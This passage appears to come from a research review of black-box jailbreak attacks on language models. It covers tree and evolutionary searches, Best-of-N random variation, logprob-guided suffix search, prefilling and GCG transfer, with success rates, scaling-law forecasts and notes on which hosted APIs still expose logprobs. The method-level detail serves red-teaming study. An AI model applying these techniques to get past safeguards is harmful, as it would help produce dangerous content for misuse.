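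Evolutionary searches also reuse what has worked, but they change the prompts differently. GPTFuzzer mutates existing jailbreaks and keeps the best variants, whereas TAP starts from the bare request. In He and colleagues' tests with up to 100 calls, GPTFuzzer averaged 43.7% success and 62.4 calls. Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary method that tries to keep its prompts diverse, averaged 65.9% and 48.8 calls, but its success varied widely by model, with 98% on Llama 3.1 70B and 0% on GPT-oss 120B.

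### Searching over conversations

TAP, like PAIR, sends each prompt to the target in a separate conversation. A multi-turn search instead builds its tree from conversations with the target. An API allows this because the user's program normally sends the earlier turns with each request, so it can continue the same conversation in several ways.

Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, describe a search of this kind, which an AI system called Zochi devised and tested, with people checking the results. At each turn, the attacker model writes several possible next messages for every surviving conversation. A judge scores each reply m from 0, for a refusal, to 10, for full compliance. The program ranks conversations by their total score so far,

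Γ = γ(m₁) + γ(m₂) + … + γ(mₜ)

where γ(mᵢ) is the score of the reply at turn i. A conversation with scores of 2, 3 and 4 has a total of 9, so it ranks above one with scores of 0, 0 and 6. The search thus favours conversations in which the target has made repeated small concessions. The attacker model builds on these concessions in later messages, including messages in other branches.

On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection, with conversations of at most five turns, Tempest reached these rates:

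| Target | Success | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 44.0 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 51.8 |

The success rate on GPT-4 was 41% with one branch and 97% with five. This doesn't isolate the value of the tree, because five branches also make many more calls than one. A better comparison is with GOAT, an earlier multi-turn attack that follows one conversation at a time. GOAT succeeded on 46.6% of requests against GPT-4 in one attempt and on 87.9% in ten, with a total of 60 calls. Starting again therefore achieved most of the improvement over a single conversation, and the tree added about nine points with somewhat fewer calls.

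*MUSE* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a neglected branch, whereas TAP and Tempest never return to a branch after discarding it. Each run plays a conversation through to its end or to a success, then updates the record of every node along the way. The next run chooses its path by weighing how well each branch has done against how rarely the search has tried it. After each turn, the program also puts the original harmful question to the target to see whether it will now answer. Every turn therefore requires two target calls, and N runs of at most T turns can require up to 2 × N × T calls, or 100 for ten runs of five turns.

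DialTree, by Guo and colleagues, uses tree search to train the attacker model but not during the attack. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, is trained in practice conversations with a smaller Llama model. The program removes malformed and off-topic branches, then randomly chooses which of the rest to keep instead of ranking them by score. Training rewards the attacker model for conversations that end in a jailbreak.

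The trained model then attacked hosted targets without tree search, in conversations of five turns by default. It averaged 82.7% across the six hosted models where TAP had averaged 18.2%, and reached 71% on Claude Sonnet 4. DialTree is not strictly query-only, because during training the tree search sent all its calls to the small Llama as a surrogate.

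## Why does random variation succeed when it is repeated often enough?

Much of the success of PAIR and TAP seems to come from trying many different openings. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that keeps only that part. It makes small random changes to a harmful request, sends the changed request to the target, and repeats this until a judge marks an answer as harmful or the budget runs out. The attack needs no attacker model and doesn't use the results of failed attempts, so an attacker can send all the calls at once.

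For text, the program shuffles letters inside words, switches letters between upper and lower case, and replaces a few characters, but a person can still read the result.

### Results on the models of 2024

Hughes and colleagues tested the attack on 159 HarmBench requests. The table shows the share that succeeded on six hosted models, after the researchers checked the flagged answers by hand.

| Target | Text, 100 calls | Text, 1,000 calls | Text, 10,000 calls | Images, 7,200 calls | Audio, 7,200 calls |
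|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 67% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 88% | – |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When the researchers sent each request once, unchanged, only 0.6% succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker could.

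For images, the program wrote the request inside a picture and varied the font, colours, size and position. For audio, it varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sounds of a spoken request. Images worked less well than text on every model, but audio worked better than text on both Gemini models.

At 2024 prices, 100 text calls on GPT-4o cost about $9 including the judge, and 10,000 cost $866. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most expensive target, at $3,428 for 10,000 calls. The paper doesn't make clear whether these costs cover one request or all 159.

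Circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it begins to produce harmful content, still let 52% of requests through on a small Llama model, compared with 94% without it. Early reasoning models were also vulnerable. Hughes and colleagues reported a success rate of 69.2% on o1-mini after 3,000 calls in the discussion under their LessWrong post, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, and added o1 to the list of vulnerable models in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025, though all of the models mentioned here are now old.

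### Why change the prompt at all?

If every call has the same independent chance p of success, the probability of at least one success in N calls is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This approaches 1 as N grows if p is above zero, so repeated attempts will eventually succeed. On average, the first success takes 1/p calls, which is 100 calls if p is 1% and 10,000 if p is 0.01%.

In Best-of-N, p depends on both which variation the program produces and how the target happens to answer it. If only the second mattered, an attacker could repeat the original request. Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending each unchanged request 500 times. With the same number of calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 3.5 times as many requests as repetition did on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper reports factors of 22 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the success rates beside these factors match its cost table only if the two names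 are swapped.

The researchers also set the target's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. Repeating the unchanged request then achieved almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Best-of-N still worked, though its success rate fell by between 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The changes to the prompt must therefore account for much of the success.

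Successful prompts often failed when they were sent again. Over 100 repeats of each prompt at the normal temperature, the share of harmful answers ranged from 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, a prompt tended to work either nearly every time or almost never.

These results suggest that a few variations have a good chance of success and most have very little. Suppose, for example, that one variation in 500 has a 40% chance and the rest, including the original wording, have none. Then p is 0.08%, so Best-of-N succeeds about 8% of the time within 100 calls and almost always within 10,000, while repeating the original wording never succeeds.

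Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that would help an attacker predict which variations would work. The successful changes had no clear relation to the content of the request, and the target models couldn't distinguish successful prompts from failed ones.

### Why the average rises slowly

An attack success rate covers many requests, whose chances of success can differ widely. In each row of this table, a single call succeeds 1% of the time on average.

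| Chance of success per call | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| A tenth have 10%, the rest have zero | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| A tenth have 9%, the rest have 0.11% | 1% | 7% | 19% | 70% |

The last two rows are almost the same at 10 calls but very different at 1,000, so a test with few calls can't distinguish requests that never succeed from requests that rarely do.

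Real requests also vary in how likely they are to succeed. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) repeated the text attack on Llama 3 8B with the same number of HarmBench requests, and the judge marked 26,946 of 795,000 answers (3.4%) as harmful. If every request had that chance of success on each call, 95% of them would succeed within 87 calls. On the similar Llama 3.1 8B, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reaching 95% took 484 calls, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

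Hughes and colleagues found that success rates roughly followed a power law:

−ln(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted for each model. Once most requests have been jailbroken, the left side is close to the share that have not. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side fell from 0.89 at 100 calls to 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in calls nearly halved it, which corresponds to a b of about 0.28. If this continued, the success rate would rise from 78% at 10,000 calls to about 88% at 100,000.

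This power-law decline is much slower than the formula for a single request suggests. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so the chance that all N attempts at a request fail should shrink exponentially as N grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that individual requests in the Best-of-N data behave this way. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because some requests have an extremely small p.

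After N calls, most requests whose per-call success probability p is well above 1/N have succeeded, while most with p well below 1/N have not. The share that has not yet succeeded therefore depends on how many requests have p below about 1/N. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to N^(−b), which gives the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average also requires this kind of distribution near zero.

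The same account explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with resistance falling faster than any power law. Every request succeeded at least once within the budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average decline.

### Forecasting from small samples

A developer may want to estimate the risk from 10,000 calls without paying for them. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 text calls per request and predicted the success rate at 10,000, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break, partly because the method gave requests that had failed in all 1,000 calls no chance of ever succeeding. Giving those requests small guessed chances instead cut the error on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 points to 0.9 for text, but made the image forecast 32 points too high.

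Fitting a straight line to the logarithms, as this method does, has other problems. The rates at different values of N come from the same calls, so their errors are correlated. The trend at small N also may not continue at larger N. When Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested such fits in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, some predicted success rates above 100%. Their own method estimates how p varies across requests and uses more of its test calls on the hardest ones.

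SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, also estimates the distribution of p. It assumes a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, in which a parameter α governs how many requests have p near zero. SABER makes n calls per request, estimates α from the number of successes on each, and scales up the measured rate:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

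For example, suppose the attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 calls and α is 0.4. The share that still fails is 40% at 100 calls and 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, at 1,000 calls, so the predicted success rate rises to about 84%.

SABER used 100 calls per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 calls, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true probability of success, had a mean error of 12.04 points. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Its predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, usually by less than three points.

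The same experiments show that results from the first call can be misleading. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse at first than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack suffixes. By the 15th call they had overtaken it, and within 1,000 calls they reached a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

Forecasts tend to be too low, perhaps partly because the exponent isn't constant. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used up to 10,000 calls per request on small open-weight models and found that the exponent kept rising, so more calls helped the attacker more than a fixed power law would predict. Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. Its forecasts of the share of requests that had not yet succeeded were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7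 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta distribution on the two models tested.

However, Biroli's fit used 30,000 answers per request (300 to each of 100 variations) to predict the result of only 10,000 calls. Most of the experiments also added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which requires access to the weights.

Other evidence suggests that the power law can become an exponential. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, observed this change when they added suffixes from GCG, the gradient-based search, to requests for a small Llama model. They argue that a strong enough attack leaves no requests with p near zero, so even the hardest requests succeed quickly. The power law persisted when they attacked a stronger GPT model.

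Biroli suspects that such exponential endings come from the limited size of the test set. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on most of the others, the average follows that request's exponential curve. If so, forecasts far beyond the tested budget depend heavily on a few hard requests that happened to be on the list.

All these forecasts assume independent calls to a target that doesn't change. They don't apply to PAIR or TAP, which use earlier replies, or to a provider that blocks a user after many near-identical prompts.

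### Starting from a better prompt

An attacker can save calls by raising p. Hughes and colleagues did this by putting the same passage before every request and applying the random changes to both the passage and the request. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This passage alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests, but adding it to Best-of-N cut the number of calls needed to reach a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 218.

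*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents LIAR, which replaces the random typing errors with readable text. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writes N different endings for the request, and the program sends each version to the target. GPT-2 acts as an attacker model but gets no feedback, so LIAR is still a form of Best-of-N.

LIAR succeeded on 33% of AdvBench requests with one call, 60% with 10 and 79% with 100, averaged over six targets that included the older open-weight models Vicuna and Llama 2. GCG reached 86% with a single prompt but took about 15 minutes to compute each one, while LIAR generated a prompt in less than a tenth of a second. LIAR therefore needs less of the attacker's computing time but more calls to the target.

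Beetham and colleagues also proved that LIAR's average attack score is at most D / (N − 1) below that of an ideal writer of such endings, where D measures how much the ideal writer's output differs from GPT-2's. This limit shrinks as N grows, but D could be very large for a well-defended target, so the proof doesn't guarantee success within a practical budget.

### How many of the successes are real?

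Thousands of calls give the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. Hughes and colleagues reduced this risk by ignoring flagged answers that were very short, repeated the request, or only tried to decode the altered text. They then read every remaining flagged answer themselves. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if it was incomplete, so some successes are partial.

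A false alarm could also lower the published rate by ending the search early. If the researchers later rejected the answer, the request counted as a failure, even though more calls might have succeeded. They think this is why the rate appears to level off at large N on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

Requests that needed more calls on one model tended to need more on others, which is further evidence that the successes weren't just noise. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of calls each one needed, and the rank correlations between models were typically 0.6 to 0.8. Purely random judge errors would not produce this correlation, although a judge that repeatedly made mistakes on the same requests could.

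Results are less certain in studies that rely on automatic judges. Biroli found that Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of a set of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same set. In a blind human audit of 500 answers, only 14% of the answers Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged. If every call had a 4.4% chance of being flagged, about 99% of requests would appear to succeed within 100 calls, even though most of the flags were wrong.

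The judges also missed real jailbreaks. In the audit, 3% of the answers that both had passed as harmless were harmful. Both judges passed more than 95% of all answers, so the jailbreaks they missed probably outnumbered the ones they caught.

Biroli's forecasting method worked about as well with either judge's labels, but the predicted rates differed. This limits what SABER's small errors show, because Feng and colleagues compared its forecasts with automatic judges' verdicts. A forecast can accurately predict how often a judge will flag an answer and still be wrong about how often the target gives real help.

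## What can an attacker do with token probabilities?

An attacker can use token probabilities (logprobs) to tell which of two refused prompts came closer to working. Random variation uses no information from failed attempts, and PAIR and TAP use only a judge's score for each reply, which is the same for two flat refusals even if one prompt came much closer. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used logprobs to guide a random search that succeeded on nearly every request tried, including all of those sent to GPT-4o. Since then, providers have stopped returning logprobs for many of their strongest models.

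### Why a probability is a better guide than a refusal

Suppose prompt A gives a 0.01% chance that the reply opens with a compliant word such as "Sure", and prompt B gives a 0.02% chance. B is twice as good, but both almost always produce a refusal. An attacker who sent each prompt 10,000 times would expect one compliant opening from A and two from B, which is too few to tell them apart. With logprobs, the attacker can compare the two prompts using one call for each.

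The text is even less informative at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most likely token. The opening word then stays the same until the compliant word becomes the most likely, so a prompt that gives the compliant word a 40% chance can look no better than one that gives it 0.01%.

The first word is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. A model can open with "Sure" and then refuse or write something useless, so the attacker still needs a judge to read the full answer.

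### How the search works

The attacker first puts the harmful request into a hand-written template, a set of instructions designed to make the model comply. The search then looks for a suffix, a string of tokens to add to the prompt. If x is the request in its template, s is the suffix and t is the chosen opening token, the attacker wants the suffix

s* = argmax over s of log P(t | x + s)

where P is the probability that the target's reply begins with t. The search has four steps:

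1. Send the prompt with a starting suffix and read the logprob of t.
2. Replace a few neighbouring tokens, at a random position in the suffix, with random ones.
3. Send the new prompt. If the logprob of t has risen, keep the change. Otherwise, go back to the previous suffix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full answer satisfies the judge or the budget runs out.

GCG also changes a suffix in small steps, but it needs gradients to choose promising replacements. Random search needs only one number from each call. Here is how a search might begin, with invented figures:

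| Prompt | Chance of compliant opening | Logprob | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting suffix | 0.01% | −9.2 | – |
| Change 1 | 0.004% | −10.1 | Reject |
| Change 2 | 0.05% | −7.6 | Keep |
| Change 3 | 0.03% | −8.1 | Reject |
| Change 4 | 0.9% | −4.7 | Keep |

All five prompts would nearly always produce a refusal, but the chance of a compliant opening has risen 90-fold.

Because the search only accepts improvements, it can get stuck on a suffix that no small change improves. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore allowed up to 10 restarts of up to 10,000 steps each. They also started the search for harder requests from a suffix that had worked on an easy one, which they call self-transfer. This helps because a suffix can make the model more likely to answer in general.

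Hosted models made the search harder in two ways. First, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only a few of the most likely tokens, so an attacker could not measure progress unless the compliant word was already among them. A good template made this more likely. Attackers could also bring other words into the list with logit_bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, until OpenAI changed the API so that the setting no longer affected the returned logprobs. Second, GPT models returned slightly different logprobs for identical prompts, so an attacker could mistake a random fluctuation for an improvement.

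### How much the logprobs contributed

Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested the attack on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their results for four targets show how much the template achieved without any search:

| Target | Template alone | Full attack | What the full attack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
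| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% | Search and self-transfer |
| Llama 2 (open-weight) | 0% | 100% | Search and self-transfer |
| R2D2 (open-weight) | 90% | 100% | Search |

The logprobs contributed nothing on GPT-3.5 Turbo and several open-weight models, including Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, because the template alone worked on every request. R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist GCG, needed a different template containing examples. That template worked on all but five requests, and the search succeeded on those five.

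The search mattered much more on GPT-4 Turbo, where it and self-transfer together raised the number of successful requests from 14 to 48 out of 50. Both were also essential on Llama 2, which had resisted PAIR and TAP. Searching from a fresh suffix failed on some requests there, and adding self-transfer brought the success rate to 100%. The attack also reached 100% on GPT-4o with search, self-transfer and a template adapted to that model.

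The paper gives average step counts only for open-weight models, so it is harder to say how many target calls these successes took. The limits allow up to 100,000 steps per request, compared with 60 calls in PAIR's original budget, though most searches didn't need a restart. Each step requires the target to generate only one token, but the provider still sees every call.

It is also unclear whether logprobs beat brute force with the same number of calls. Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o within 10,000 calls, without logprobs or a template. That test used different requests, and people checked the flagged answers. The 100% figure depends on GPT-4's judgments, and GPT-4 counted some failed attacks as successes in the TAP experiments.

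The paper's 100% success rate on Claude models did not involve a logprob search on Claude, because Anthropic's API did not return logprobs. The researchers instead used two other attacks:

- **Transfer.** They sent Claude prompts with a suffix that they had optimised on GPT-4. This is unusual for a transfer attack because the stand-in was itself a hosted model.
- **Prefilling.** Anthropic's API allowed users to write the beginning of the model's reply, so the researchers wrote a compliant opening and let Claude continue from it.

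Every Claude model of the time was vulnerable to at least one of these attacks when the researchers made repeated attempts. Prefilling makes the suffix search unnecessary because it inserts the compliant opening that the search tries to make more likely.

### A genetic search that needs only text

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to optimise a suffix without logprobs. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines the best of them, to look for a universal suffix that would work on many requests, including ones not used in the search.

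The algorithm starts with 10, 20 or 30 random suffixes. It adds each suffix to 50 harmful requests, collects the target's answers and compares them with a compliant opening written for each request. To make the comparison, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The suffix's score is based on the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is higher when the texts are closer in meaning:

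score(s) = average over requests of cos(E(answer), E(compliant opening))

Here E is the embedding model. To make the next generation, the algorithm keeps the best fifth of the suffixes unchanged. To fill the rest, it repeatedly picks two suffixes at random and takes the better one as a parent. It then splices pairs of parents together at a random point and randomly replaces some of the tokens.

The similarity score helps guide the search, but much less than a logprob does. If a change makes compliance more likely but the model still refuses in the same words, the score stays the same. The algorithm also needs answers to many requests to score one suffix. With 10 suffixes, 100 generations and 50 requests per suffix, a search takes 10 × 100 × 50 = 50,000 target calls, and with 30 suffixes it takes 150,000. However, the attacker runs this search only once and can then try the finished suffix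 on each new request with a single call.

Lapid and colleagues tested the suffixes on requests they had kept out of the search. The average success rate was 94.0% to 95.5% on Vicuna-7B, depending on the embedding model, and 97.8% to 98.7% on the 7B version of Llama 2. Larger populations did not clearly improve the results, so the extra 100,000 calls seem to have helped little.

These success rates are probably much too high. They imply that Llama 2 was easier to jailbreak than Vicuna, the reverse of what PAIR's results showed. The researchers told the targets to begin with a set phrase if they knew the answer, and counted a reply as a success if it began with that phrase and contained none of a short list of refusal phrases. Even without a suffix, 16.3% of requests to Llama 2 passed this test. In one published example of a success, the target answered a request about poisoning a water supply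 with advice on controlling garden pests.

The experiment also did not test any hosted models. It shows that a text-only search can reliably change how a small model begins its reply, but it is weak evidence that the search can get harmful help from a well-defended model.

### Which providers still return logprobs

The best hosted models of late 2026 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they write their visible answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells users to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Several cheaper or older models offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so their users can't get logprobs. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest flagship.

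Google, by contrast, announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Users later got errors when they requested logprobs from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, according to the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* A developer asked whether this was a bug (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and a reply on Google's developer forum described the change as intended for all "3.X models".

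| Models | Logprobs in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3 series | No, according to the forum reply |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to one developer |
| Claude | No sign that Anthropic has introduced them |

The evidence on Google is weaker than that on OpenAI because it comes from forum posts, which leave it unclear whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. Users' reports on Gemini 2.5 also conflict. J_Kvt still received logprobs from 2.5 Flash, while a user in the other thread reported that logprobs had stopped working on 2.5.

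Even when an API offers logprobs, it may provide too few for a search that needs thousands of steps. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, another thread on Google's forum, a user of an earlier Gemini API reported hitting a daily limit after three calls.

### Can users still write the start of a reply?

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling for tasks such as making Claude answer in a fixed format. It didn't work with extended thinking, the company's name for visible reasoning before an answer.

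Newer Claude models have dropped support for prefilled replies. Requests that include one already returned an error on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), such requests also fail on Claude Fable 5, released in June, and can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The notes warn that this may break software written for Haiku 4.5, which implies that Haiku 4.5 accepted prefilled replies. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still lists Haiku 4.5 as a current model, so the attack may still work on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another older model, was due to retire on 30 November 2026.

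These restrictions may have as much to do with how models reason as with security. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the first visible word depends on that reasoning, which can differ from call to call. A logprob from one call would be a noisier guide, even if the API returned it. A user who writes the start of the answer also disrupts the normal order, in which the model reasons before it replies.

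### How much of the attack survives

An attacker can no longer run the logprob search directly on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or, it seems, the Gemini 3 models. The attacker can instead estimate the missing probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting the compliant openings. But distinguishing a 1% chance from a 2% chance with reasonable confidence takes more than 1,000 calls per prompt. A search of 1,000 steps would then need over a million calls, and smaller probabilities would need even more.

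The search should still run on OpenAI models that let users switch off reasoning, but it may not succeed, because the published results are for much older models with different safety training. Logprobs also give the attacker no information about separate safeguard classifiers. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6, which has optional reasoning, is writing its answer. Even if a suffix made the model almost certain to begin helpfully, these classifiers could still block the response.

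Removing logprobs does not stop the hand-written template, which needs no special access. The template alone defeated GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it worked on only 28% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, and providers can train newer models to refuse a template once they know about it. Attackers can still run the complete search on open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read all of its token probabilities. To attack a hosted model without logprobs, they have to rely on the resulting suffix transferring to it.

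## How well do attacks built on open models transfer to hosted ones?

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023), which introduced GCG, showed that suffixes computed on small open-weight models could work on several leading hosted models of the time. Later researchers found this kind of transfer much less reliable, and it has mostly failed on the hosted models of 2025. Prompts in ordinary language seem to transfer better.

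### How GCG works

Like the logprob search, GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to start its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. Without the restatement, the search could find a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke, because the model would agree to that too.

The search minimises a loss, a number that falls as the opening becomes more likely. If x is the request followed by the suffix and t is the opening, the loss is

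L(x) = −log P(t | x)

Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1%, 50% and 80%, each given the tokens before it. The whole opening has a probability of 0.04%, and the loss is 7.8. A change to the suffix that doubles the first probability lowers the loss to 7.1.

Each step of the search changes one token:

1. For every position in the suffix, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token. This estimates how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary took that position.
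2. It makes a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. It picks a random batch of swaps from the shortlists and runs the model on each one to measure the true loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and returns to step 1.

The program needs step 3 because the estimates are often wrong. The gradient describes very small changes, while replacing a whole token is a large one. The estimates still save a lot of work. A 20-token suffix and Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow about 640,000 single swaps, but Zou and colleagues measured only 512 per step. Over 500 steps that makes 256,000 measurements, which is the query count the first PAIR paper gave for GCG.

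An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but chooses one position in advance at each step. GCG considers every position, which made a large difference. When the goal was to make Vicuna output an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. On Llama 2, the rates were 57% and 3%.

To find a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses for several requests. It starts with one request and includes another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. A suffix computed on Llama 2 with 25 requests worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new ones.

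The program can also add up the losses from several surrogate models, which should favour suffixes that don't depend on the quirks of one model. Combining the gradients is straightforward only if the models divide text into the same tokens. RAILS, the method in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026), uses only a model's scores for possible next tokens, so it can combine surrogates with different tokenizers.

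### Transfer rates in 2023

Zou and colleagues computed two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. The table shows the percentage that succeeded on each hosted model.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
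| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row, which contains the best-known figures, is an ASR@4 for the GPT and Claude models because it allows up to four calls per request, far fewer than PAIR's 60 or 90. For PaLM-2, the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, so its 66.0% allowed up to 32 calls.

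The differences between rows are harder to interpret. Adding Guanaco seems to have raised the rate on Claude Instant from 2.6% to 37.6%, but this compares one suffix with the better of two others. GCG searches from different random seeds can produce suffixes of very different quality, so chance could account for part of the gain. Joining the suffixes raised the rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the longer prompt and returned a request for clarification.

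More computation on the surrogates did not always improve transfer. In the run with four surrogates, success on hosted models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates had not gone back up. Zou and colleagues suspected that the search was overfitting to details of the surrogates that other models don't share.

Claude 2 resisted nearly every attempt. The researchers thought that a content filter in Claude's chat interface might have contributed to this.

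### Attempts to reproduce the transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim of universal transfer on 13 open-weight models. They computed three suffixes for each of the three surrogate combinations that had worked best in 2023. Some worked on the chat models Guanaco 7B and MPT-7B. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and a version of Starling 7B, the average gain over sending the request alone was zero.

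Several parts of the experiment had changed:

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 388 new AdvBench requests | The 25 used to compute the suffix, from a more varied subset |
| Judge | Refusal phrases, with some human judgement | Llama Guard |
| Result reported | Often the best suffix, or any that worked | Average over three suffixes, minus the rate without one |
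| Open-weight targets | A mixed group, few with thorough safety training | 13 models, six with preference training for safety |

Using the same 25 requests for the search and the test should have made success easier, so the choice of requests doesn't explain the failures. The selection did remove much of the repetition in AdvBench, where 25 of the original requests contain the word "bomb".

Like any check for refusal phrases, the old judge can count nonsense as a success. It can also count a harmful answer with a warning attached as a failure, because its list, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces, includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical". Llama Guard missed nearly half of the real jailbreaks in the PAIR researchers' comparison, so it could have halved a success rate, but it couldn't have reduced a high one to zero.

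Transfer probably depended most on the targets' safety training. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had all been through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to these models, even from one to another. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 7B didn't reliably work on Llama 2 13B, or vice versa.

Some of these failures happened before any transfer. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that same model by only 4 percentage points on average. The researchers stopped each search after 24 hours, and many searches on well-defended models had found nothing by then. These failures are poor evidence about whether working suffixes transfer, but they do show how unreliable the procedure is for an attacker, who needs both the search and the transfer to succeed.

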